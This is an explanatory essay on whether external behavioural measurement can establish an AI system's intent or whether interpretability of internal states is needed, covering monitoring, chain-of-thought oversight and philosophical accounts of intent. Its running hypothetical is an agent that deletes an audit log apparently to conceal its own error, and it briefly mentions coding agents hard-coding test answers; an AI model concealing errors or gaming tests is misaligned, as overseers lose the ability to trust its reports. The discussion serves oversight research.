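# Whether External Measurement of AI Behaviour Can Replace Interpreting a Model's Internal Reasoning

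## What can be observed outside a model and what can be read inside it

Investigators can study an artificial intelligence (AI) system through external measurement, drawing conclusions from its answers, its actions, the files it changes, and the time and power it uses to run. They can also use internal inspection, which means reading and sometimes altering the numbers inside the system. CeSIA's *Evaluation Techniques*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes this as the difference between what a model does and how it does it, and adds that the vast majority of evaluations still measure only behaviour.

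The two approaches compete most directly as ways to determine a system's intent, meaning what it acts to bring about rather than what it causes by accident or as a side effect. Some researchers think external measurement can settle questions of intent, others think this requires looking inside the system, and others think neither is enough alone.

### How a language model produces its output

Most current AI assistants run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this step thousands of times for a long answer.

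Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe its parts as reading from and writing to a shared "residual stream", a running set of numbers for each token that passes from the first layer to the last. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer ℓ makes two additions to the stream:

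h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. The term a(ℓ) comes from attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The term m(ℓ) comes from a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the numbers for the input text plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single component contributed to a result.

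The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the stream. They are set during training and normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes between its input and output on a given run, including h(ℓ), and they differ with every input. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the weights encode, so a company can have every number in its model without knowing what most of them do.

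An agent is a language model combined with software that carries out the model's requests. The model writes a tool call, a text request for the software to run a command or open a web page. The software executes the call and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

### The layers of the execution footprint

The execution footprint is everything a running model leaves outside itself. Users, outside auditors and developers see different parts of it.

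| Layer | User | Outside auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Often a summary or nothing | Sometimes in full | In full |
| Tool calls and their results | If the product displays them | In the auditor's own tests | In the traffic it records |
| Changes to files and networks | On machines the user controls | In test environments | On its own systems |
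| Messages to other agents | Seldom | In test environments | On its own systems |
| Timing and resource use | Response time, often a count of billed tokens | The same, over many repeated runs | Detailed server records |
| Power draw and other physical emissions | Only with a sensor at the hardware | Only with a sensor at the hardware | Where it or its data-centre operator takes measurements |

Files are the longest-lasting layer. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) defines an agent's storage footprint as all the bytes attributable to a run that are present after it and were absent before it. The study gave each run a fresh workspace and compared lists of its files from before and after. It sorted the results into decisions (the model's outputs), observations (what tools sent back), derivations (snapshots and summaries made by the surrounding software) and duplicates. Much of the record of a run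 thus comes from the software around the model. The definition counts only what a run adds, so it leaves out deletions, which appear instead as files missing from the second list or as commands in a stored trace, if the software kept one.

Timing and power draw provide coarser information. A model that takes a minute to return one word has probably written a lot of text that the user cannot see. Cryptographers have recovered secret keys from the timing and power use of chips since the 1990s, so these signals can reveal more than one might expect. But a data centre usually processes many people's requests together, which makes it harder to isolate the signals from any one run. It is also much easier to learn from these signals how much computing took place than what it was about.

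What an outside auditor can see depends largely on what the developer allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the network assigned to each token. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the whole system and retrain it. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days instead of weeks. For example, two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Wider access can leak trade secrets and takes up staff time, which gives companies reason to limit it.

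There are exceptions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent evaluation group METR received access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with the models' raw written reasoning. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can look inside.

Developers can combine the two approaches on their own systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to have one language model review another's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both, alongside ordinary network monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that checks activations at its lowest layer and has a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent above it.

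### What researchers can read and alter inside

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas, so researchers cannot just look up what each one stands for and have built several tools to get around this. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into a large number of simpler components, many of which respond to one recognisable idea. Circuit analysis maps the components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to put activations into words. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with those from another run to see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations to push behaviour in one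 direction.

Patching and steering are experiments, whereas a probe by itself shows only that some information is present. Researchers disagree over whether the term "mechanistic interpretability" should cover both. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that the narrowest use of the term requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output, which excludes both input-output testing and reading activations without intervening on them. A broader use covers any study of a model's internals, which can be called internal inspection.

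External measurement, like interpretability, can use controlled experiments. External experiments change the model's input, for example by changing one word in an instruction and running the agent again, while interpretability experiments change the model's internals, such as its activations.

### Why written reasoning falls between the two

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or between their actions. The network produces this reasoning token by token, like the rest of its output, and anyone with access can read it without special tools, so it belongs to the execution footprint. Charnock and colleagues accordingly count reading it as black-box access.

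People still read a model's written reasoning as evidence of what happens inside it, and the way a transformer works gives them some reason to. Each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence. In a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results into the text for the next pass to use, which makes the written reasoning part of the computation. But a short calculation can be done without writing anything down, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the text includes everything that shaped the answer.

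Overseers tend to list written reasoning separately because it is both an output they can observe and evidence of what happens inside the model. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four places where oversight can work: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends watching the text for "the intent to misbehave", which means using the text as evidence of something beyond it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls chain of thought a fragile window into the AI's reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent.

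### The deleted audit log

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a server and tells it to tidy the machine up. Early in the session, the agent overwrites a configuration file it should have left alone, and the server's audit log, which lists who did what and when, records the error. The agent then deletes temporary files, old archives and the audit log, and reports that the clean-up is complete.

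There are at least three explanations:

- **Blunder.** The agent ran a command to empty a folder of stale files, and the log happened to be in that folder.
- **Misreading.** The agent took old logs for clutter and the deletion for part of its task.
- **Cover-up.** The agent deleted the log because it contained the evidence of the agent's own error.

In all three cases, this run leaves the same commands in the same order, the same closing report and the same missing file. The written reasoning is also the same, and mentions only the need to free up disk space. Timing and power draw match as closely as the machine's instruments can measure. The three cases involve three different possible agents, and the company does not know which one it has. The agents must differ because a model with the same weights, given the same text, computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

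The instruction to "tidy the server" leaves room for all three explanations. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, calls the difference between what a user asks of an agent and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap", and here that gap is wide. The explanations also resemble the mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies that UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026) observes that monitoring actions without the reasoning gives a baseline of oversight where harmful actions are "obviously incriminating". Deleting a log during a clean-up is not obviously incriminating, but the company's response should depend heavily on why the agent did it. After a blunder, the company might restrict the commands the agent can run, and after a misreading it might write better instructions. After a cover-up, it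 would have to doubt everything else the agent had reported.

### Three senses of intent

Whether the agent intended to hide its error depends partly on what "intended" means.

Intent can be understood as a pattern in behaviour across circumstances. On this view, the agent intends to hide its errors if it deletes records that contain them, finds another way to delete those records when the first is blocked, and leaves other records alone. One run cannot show this pattern, so an investigator would have to repeat the task with no earlier error, with the log in a different folder, or with a second copy stored elsewhere, and check whether the agent deletes whichever records show the error and no others. A claim of intent in this sense is about what the agent would do, and it can be true whatever the model's activations look like.

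Intent can also mean an internal state that causes the behaviour. In that sense, the deletion was a cover-up only if the model's activations represented the error and its concealment, and this representation led the agent to delete the log. A probe might find the representation, but to show that it caused the deletion, a researcher would have to change it and check whether the agent still deleted the log.

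Either of these senses can apply to a model without the other. Training might give a model many small tendencies that together keep its errors out of the record, without any single internal state that represents concealment. Another model might have such a state but never act on it in any situation that anyone tests.

The law has its own notion of intent, which it developed for people. The American Model Penal Code, for example, grades a defendant's state of mind as purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and courts usually infer the grade from conduct, words and circumstances. A human administrator who deleted the log by mistake would be careless at worst. One who misread the task would have destroyed the log knowingly, but without aiming to conceal anything. Only one who deleted it as a cover-up would have the purpose that evidence-tampering offences typically require. Courts try people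 and companies, not software, so an AI agent's "intent" would bear mainly on what its developer or operator should have foreseen or prevented. Even so, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) already uses the words "guilty" and "conspiracy" to describe the conduct of AI agents in the summer of 2026, and argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

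## The case that meaning and intent can be measured from outside

Some philosophers hold that what a speaker means and what an agent wants are facts about how they behave across circumstances. If so, an observer with enough of the right behavioural evidence has missed nothing about meaning or intent, and reading a model's activations could at best give the same answer faster.

Nobody seems to have argued explicitly that a model's meaning can be measured through its execution footprint. This section reconstructs the argument from ideas that philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers developed mostly for other subjects. Software engineers use "footprint" in a related sense. The University of Zurich's *Dynamic Footprinting* describes a method that runs an operation on a software design, logs every access to an object's state and every call to another operation, and uses the log to identify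 which parts of the design the operation touched. That kind of footprint shows what an operation used, but inferring what a system means or intends from it takes more argument.

### Interpreting a stranger

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson considered what an interpreter could find out about speakers of an unknown language, starting with no dictionary and no knowledge of their beliefs. The interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it otherwise, that is some evidence that the sentence means that it is raining.

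Kurt's acceptance of the sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes about the weather. If he accepts it on a dry day, he may be mistaken, or the sentence may mean something else. Davidson addressed this with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about plain matters, finds the meanings that best fit this assumption across many sentences, and treats the remaining exceptions as false beliefs. Davidson later added preferences to the evidence so that one procedure would identify beliefs, desires and meanings together.

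Davidson went further in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), where he held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs. He allowed that several interpretations might fit equally well, and compared them to giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Davidson's interpreter observes the speaker's surroundings as well as the speech, and transcripts would be of little use without the situations that prompted them. For an AI agent, the evidence therefore has to include the instructions it received, the tools it had and the state of the server.

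Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by thinking about prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation. He called the third method the intentional stance. Nobody can predict a good chess program's next move from the voltages in its chips, but a person who assumes that it wants to win and can see the board will often get the move right. On Dennett's account, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further test to pass. The usual reason for rejecting this view is Ned Block's objection that a machine could hold a perfect conversation by looking up stored replies.

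In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it can be used to describe the data in less space than a complete list would take. For example, "it protects its queen" replaces thousands of separate facts about a chess program's moves. By the same standard, "it hides its errors" would be true of an agent if it concisely described many deletions, omissions and misreports that would otherwise look unrelated.

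### Programs that no context can tell apart

Computer science has a more exact version of this idea. In his doctoral thesis of 1968, James Morris proposed that two pieces of program are equivalent if swapping one for the other never makes an observable difference to any larger program. Call the two pieces M and N, and write C[M] for a larger program C with M inserted in it. Then:

M ≅ N if and only if, for every C, C[M] and C[N] give the same observable result

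One piece of code might add the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Their internal steps differ, but they are equivalent if the surrounding program has access only to the answer. Compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run, rely on such equivalences whenever they replace slow code with fast code. Many computer scientists would say that the two pieces of code mean the same thing.

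Whether the two pieces differ depends on what counts as observable. A surrounding program that can read a clock can distinguish them, because the loop takes longer as n grows. Similarly, two AI models that give identical answers may still differ in the files they leave behind or the time they take, so an investigator who records more layers of the execution footprint can tell more systems apart.

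Programs that keep interacting with their surroundings have no single final answer to compare. Around 1980, Tony Hoare proposed a model for such programs in which the meaning of a process is the set of all its traces. A trace is a sequence of visible events. A simple vending machine has the empty trace, the trace "coin", the trace "coin, chocolate" and so on. The set includes sequences that have never occurred. One recorded run, such as the session in which the agent deleted the log, is only one member of the set.

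Traces turned out to be too coarse. Suppose one machine takes a coin and lets the customer choose tea or chocolate, while another takes the coin and selects one of the two itself, without showing which. Their traces are the same, yet a customer at the second machine may press "tea" and get nothing. In 1984 Stephen Brookes, Hoare and Bill Roscoe dealt with this by also recording which events the process could refuse after each trace, which a customer can discover by pressing the button. They improved the theory by observing more from outside the machine, and people who favour external measurement can hope to answer many objections in the same way.

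The parallel gives a definition that can't be used as a procedure, because nobody can run a language model in every context. It also holds only if the meaning is in the contexts.

Louis van der Elst (2026) argues in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* that if context produces meaning and the model does not simply retrieve it, searching inside a model for features or circuits that mean the same thing everywhere may be fundamentally limited. The evidence comes from a test used in physics. If ambiguous expressions had fixed readings that no context could alter, S, a combination of correlations between readings, would stay between −2 and 2. Earlier experiments found that language models break this limit, and van der Elst measured S in models spanning four orders of magnitude in size. The rate of violations had only a weak negative correlation with scores for knowledge,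 hallucination and spotting nonsense.

In physics, violating the limit is significant because experimenters stop the two measurements from influencing each other. Words in a prompt routinely influence each other, so a violation there confirms that models process words in context, which few people doubt. It doesn't show whether stable features in the activations help them do so.

### What would have changed the action

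An agent's action has many effects, and the agent aims at only some of them. Deleting an audit log hides whatever the log recorded, frees disk space and wears the disk very slightly. Several researchers have tried to define intended effects by considering what would have happened if an effect had been certain anyway.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, defines intention using an agent's probabilities and its utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent values it. Suppose an outcome were fixed at whatever the agent's chosen action would have produced, regardless of what the agent did. If another action would then have served the agent at least as well, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome. An agent may also have two aims, either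 of which would have been enough. For example, if it deletes a log both to hide an error and to free space, fixing one of these outcomes still leaves it with a reason to act. The definition therefore allows several outcomes to be fixed together, and the relevant set is the smallest one that removes the reason.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities are known. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give a related definition and use it to infer the intentions of language models and other trained agents from their behaviour. The investigator makes an outcome certain, lets the agent know, and checks whether it still acts as before. If it doesn't, it was acting to bring that outcome about.

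Suppose the company with the deleted audit log restores its server and runs the clean-up task 200 times. The software picks each token partly at random, so the runs differ. In every run, the agent makes the same error early on and then reads the log. The log records the error in 100 randomly chosen runs and omits it in the other 100, but is otherwise the same.

| | Log deleted | Log kept |
|---|---|---|
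| Log records the agent's error | 30 | 70 |
| Log does not record it | 4 | 96 |

The agent's written reasoning mentioned only disk space. But deleting the log frees almost exactly the same space in both halves of the experiment, and an old log is as much clutter in one half as in the other. If the agent were tidying, or had emptied the log's folder by mistake, it should have deleted the log about equally often in each half, which would be around 17 times each for the 34 deletions. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 30 and 4 less than once in 100,000 such experiments.

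Concealment does predict a difference. In the second hundred runs there is no record of the error to remove, so the outcome a concealing agent wants is already certain, and deletions nearly stop. Ward and colleagues describe this test. The choice of outcome matters because if the company had instead told the agent that a scheduled job would soon delete the whole log, both a tidy agent and a concealing one would have lost their reason to act, and the experiment could not have distinguished them.

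The results also help explain the original deletion. Without the error in its log, the agent would still have made the deletion in about 4 of 100 runs, so the error caused at least 26 of every 30 deletions, or 87%. If the experiment reproduces the original conditions, this is good evidence that the error caused the original deletion too. We can't be certain, because some of the 30 deletions would have happened anyway and we can't tell which ones.

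### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

Dennett's proposal suggests measuring how much better one can predict a system by assuming it has a goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this into a formula, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024).

The measure compares two ways of predicting an agent's decisions. One is to guess at random among the available options. The other is to assume that the agent pursues a utility function U with some degree of consistency, and otherwise to assume as little as possible. Mathematically, "as little as possible" means choosing, from all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, the one with the most randomness (entropy). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each option in each situation. In this maximum-entropy policy, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its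 expected utility). When β is zero the agent picks at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more reliably. For an agent whose actual policy is π, the formula is

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

p(d | s) is the probability that the maximum-entropy policy for U and β gives to decision d in situation s, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy π. A score of zero means that knowing the goal does not help predict the agent's decisions. The score reaches its maximum when the agent always takes the best option for U and no other policy does. When the goal is unknown, the investigator can try a class of utility functions and keep the one with the highest score.

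In the audit-log experiment, the agent makes one relevant decision between two options, so the highest possible score is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. At best, a utility function that depends only on whether the log survives predicts deletion in 17% of runs in both halves of the experiment. It scores 0.34 bits, mainly because the agent usually leaves logs alone. Adding a term for whether a record of the error survives allows the function to predict the observed deletion rates of 30% and 4%, which raises its score to 0.44 bits.

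A tenth of a bit per run adds up to about 19 bits over 200 runs, so the second function makes the observed results roughly 600,000 times more probable than the first does. A small part of this advantage comes from the second function's one extra adjustable parameter. In the best fit, removing the record gets about three-quarters of the weight of leaving the log in place. An agent with these weights conceals its errors when little else weighs against it, which matches the 70 runs in which it left the evidence alone.

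MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on small problems. Applying it to a language model is harder because someone has to list the model's options and decide which goals to try, and an agent that can type any command has practically endless options. A high score also depends on the situations in the test. For example, an agent that runs into any wall between it and its goal would still score well in an open field.

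### Tests that a wrong hypothesis would fail

Deletions that fit a theory of concealment would be easy to find, since any deletion hides something. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) recommend what the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

The 30-against-4 result is strong evidence against some rival explanations but not others. If the agent were only tidying, a contrast this large would almost never occur. But the agent might have learned to treat any log containing the word "error" as rubbish, which would produce the same contrast without any concealment. To test this, the company could put another user's error of the same length into the log. An agent that hides its own mistakes should mostly leave that log alone, whereas one that treats error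 messages as rubbish should delete it as often as before. Or the company could let the agent see that its supervisor already knows about the error, which makes concealment pointless but leaves the text of the log unchanged.

Friedman and Duede write that investigators can vary the model's training or standing instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see. On the effect of earlier conversation, they cite an experiment in which Geng and colleagues recorded a model's opinion on a question, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and its behaviour in a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the model had debated the subject or read about it, both its stated opinion and its choices often shifted. Geng and colleagues could establish this without settling whether the model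 "really" had beliefs.

The argument against starting with a model's internals is that different mental states can look alike there. A lawyer may accept for a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance, like belief, guides what the lawyer says and has to be reasonably consistent. Many philosophers distinguish the two by saying that acceptance changes with the practical stakes while belief changes with the evidence. A probe that finds "true" and "false" in a model's activations does not make this distinction. Telling acceptance from belief requires varying the stakes and the evidence and observing how the model responds.

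They make a similar point about intention. In experiments on Anthropic's model Claude, researchers found that when the model had settled on one rhyme for the end of a couplet, an alternative rhyme still influenced the words leading up to it. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a reason to doubt that the model commits to a plan as people do. But people also choose plans that keep a second option open, so the finding is compatible with ordinary planning. Observing what the model does when its first plan fails would be more informative.

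However, this reasoning shows only that probes on a single set of examples are too coarse, and a researcher could respond by running probes while varying the stakes. Friedman and Duede also want to use internal tools, after behaviour has supplied the hypotheses. They accept that a result in one setting may not carry over to another, and regard slow, local progress as a virtue of the method.

The weaknesses of current internal tools give their position some support. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compares four families of methods against three standards: whether a finding can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce it, and whether it predicts anything new. No family meets all three. Probing does best on reproducibility, sparse autoencoders fail on it, and reading explanations from a model's attention patterns fails all three standards. The paper concludes, however,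 that interpretability should become more rigorous, because behavioural benchmarks leave out how and why a model does something.

That criticism applies more strongly to ordinary benchmarks than to controlled experiments. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) criticise scores in the same way in *Position*. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and one by threats, and two coding agents may pass the same tests although one fixed the bug and the other hard-coded the expected answers.

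They put this formally. Let M(π) be the score of policy π, and let φ(π) be the property one wants to know, such as its strategy. If two policies have the same M but different φ, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test B must satisfy

φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂)

so that any two policies with different strategies also get different results. In the audit-log case, M could be whether the server ended up tidy, φ whether the agent conceals its errors, and B the difference between the two deletion rates. Cherep and colleagues point to a tool that intercepts web pages on their way to a shopping agent and alters one detail at a time, such as the price or the rating. With it, researchers found that leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all the details they varied.

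The formula's standard is very hard to meet because B has to separate every pair of policies that differ in φ, including any that behave differently outside tests. The formula defines what a good test would achieve but doesn't show that one exists for intent. Cherep and colleagues themselves treat interpretability as complementary. They expect behavioural tests to find the patterns worth explaining, and interpretability to explain how the model produces them.

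### How courts infer intent

Courts have decided what people intended for centuries without looking inside anyone's head. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that this is more than a workaround, because legal intent is a tool for deciding when a contract binds, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk, and was never a description of a mental state.

Proponents of external measurement find their clearest case in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The Virginia court enforced the agreement because it judged his intent by how his words and conduct would reasonably have appeared to the buyer. Criminal law depends more on what a defendant actually had in mind, but courts still convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge and purposes to them.

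Persistence is one of the signs of intent that courts look for, and Gervais and Nay tested an AI agent for it. They told the agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the job with missing software, blocked file permissions, occupied network ports and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and hardly ever repeated the command. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than in the mildest condition, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again with a new design, sometimes in another programming language.

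This is evidence of purpose in the everyday sense, but the experimenters had given the agent its goal, whereas a suspected cover-up would involve a goal that nobody assigned. The company could test for such a goal in the same way, by making the audit log read-only and comparing how hard the agent tries to get around the restriction when the log mentions its error and when it does not.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it has been deployed. Only the first two are about what the system was trying to do. Opacity counts because, if nobody can reconstruct why a system acted, requiring proof of a particular person's intent could leave victims with no remedy. The same conduct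 might therefore count as intentional in a civil claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

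## The case that internal states must be inspected

Some philosophers and safety researchers think that developers must inspect a model's internal states to answer questions about what it means or intends. Courts infer intent from conduct partly because nobody can look inside a defendant's head, but AI developers can record every number their model computes. The philosophers argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes, only some of which involve thought or purpose. The safety researchers worry that a system trying to mislead its overseers will choose its outputs to do so, whereas it probably has much less control over its activations.

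### A machine that looks up its replies

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked the idea that intelligence is a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone says. The idea is harder to refute than it looks, because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has the capacity. It also covers every remark that a judge in a Turing test might have made, so it is close to the view that meaning and intent are patterns in behaviour across circumstances.

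Block imagined an hour-long conversation test. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party responds sensibly. They might all imitate one person to keep the replies consistent. A machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. The machine would pass every such test, but Block thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had already thought of every clever thing it says.

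Block's argument allows that machines could think differently from people. He imagined Martians whose minds work on quite different principles, and held that denying them intelligence would be chauvinism. He claimed only that at least one kind of internal process, looking up stored replies, rules intelligence out. He also accepted that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. The argument therefore leaves open whether language models think, but if Block is right, their conversation alone cannot settle the question.

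Nobody could build the lookup machine. If a speaker had ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore produce its replies using far less storage, and a follower of Dennett can say that this is why behaviour is such good evidence of thought. An investigator who measured memory use as well as replies could also tell the machine from a thinker. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, so his example does not show that internal processes matter.

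Block's machine only had to be possible in principle, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. A definition of life that implied paper clips were alive would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. The claim that sensible behaviour is all there is to thought therefore fails even if the machine's lookup table is too large to build. But if no such machine can be built, sensible behaviour can still be strong evidence of thought, and this more modest claim matters more to someone investigating a real system.

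Block was writing about intelligence, but he thought older arguments had already refuted behavioural definitions of belief and desire, and those arguments bear more directly on intent. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a desire leads someone to do depends on their other mental states. A person who wants an ice cream will not reach for one if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can therefore produce the same behaviour. A person who feels no pain but badly wants to seem in pain will wince as someone in pain does. Likewise, an agent that wants a tidy server and an agent that wants to look as if it does might delete the same files in every situation anyone tests.

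Davidson would answer that interpretations which fit all the behaviour equally well are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, in that neither is more correct than the other. That is easier to accept if two agents would always behave alike than if one would act differently in an untested situation.

### Acting because of what a signal means

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, similarly criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by human psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, psychologists already know that the child's brain works much like an adult's. Even for a crow that fishes food out of a bottle with a bent straw, they can draw on evolution and studies of bird brains. They have no such background knowledge for a language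 model, and the model was also trained on a large part of the internet, so the same performance supports a weaker conclusion.

Grzankowski's example of a misleading performance is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to people's unintended cues, and failed when the questioner did not know the answer. But investigators discovered this by varying who asked the questions and what the horse could see, without examining its brain. Grzankowski admits that this part of the story supports careful behavioural testing.

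He uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation to explain what a mimic lacks. An internal state S indicates a feature F if S reliably occurs when F is present. S represents F if the system has also come to use S to produce an action because S indicates F. For example, an animal might have a brain state that occurs when ripe fruit hangs overhead. Reaching up in that state brings food, so learning strengthens the link between the state and the reaching. A thermostat also responds to a state that indicates temperature, but only because an engineer designed it to. A neural network is like the animal in this respect, because training, not an engineer's plan, determines which of its states affect its outputs.

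Researchers can inspect a model's internals to check whether a correct answer reflects understanding or a shortcut. Grzankowski describes work on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model supplies "Mary". Researchers found that some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. Grzankowski considers this closer to matching patterns than to understanding giving, although the answer alone could suggest understanding. Testing the model on a sentence that repeats both names might reveal the shortcut without inspecting its internals, but that test is much easier to think of after seeing how the components work.

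Grzankowski's most practical example involves two models that assess mortgage applications, neither of which approves any Hispanic American applicant. One model responds to an odd, irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it to reject them. Grzankowski considers only the second model's decisions bigotry, although the results are identical. A tester could distinguish the models by inventing applicants who have the odd property but a different ethnicity, but would need to know which property to vary and couldn't learn that from the list of rejections.

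### Beliefs and goals as well as concepts

Finding a representation of ethnicity would not show what the model does with it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that safety depends on a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the full proposition would still leave the system's attitude to it unknown, since a system that represents a war breaking out might believe that it has happened, think it fairly likely, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal.

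Chalmers traces his project to a disagreement between Davidson and another philosopher, David Lewis. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence. In 1974 Lewis posed the same problem with all the physical facts about a person as evidence, and asked how to "solve for the rest". For people this was only a thought experiment, since nobody has all the facts about a brain. Developers come much closer to having all the facts about a neural network, because they have its weights and activations and can rerun it under other conditions.

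Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would keep a running list of a model's attitudes. In a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen will win, then the goal of moving the queen. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades to develop. To avoid arguments over whether machines have minds, he accepts "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat could represent that a room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of heating it to 70.

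Researchers would also need rules for inferring attitudes from activations. Chalmers writes that most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. Information concerns what normally causes a state, and use concerns what the state goes on to cause. If a state normally occurs in response to cats, for example, that is a reason to think it represents cats. The central rule for desires is about use. Roughly, a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Because this rule refers to actions, researchers who inspect internal states would still need to consider behaviour. Chalmers also accepts that what a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings, in which case even a perfect record of the activations would not be enough to determine what the state represents.

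### Why safety researchers want to look inside

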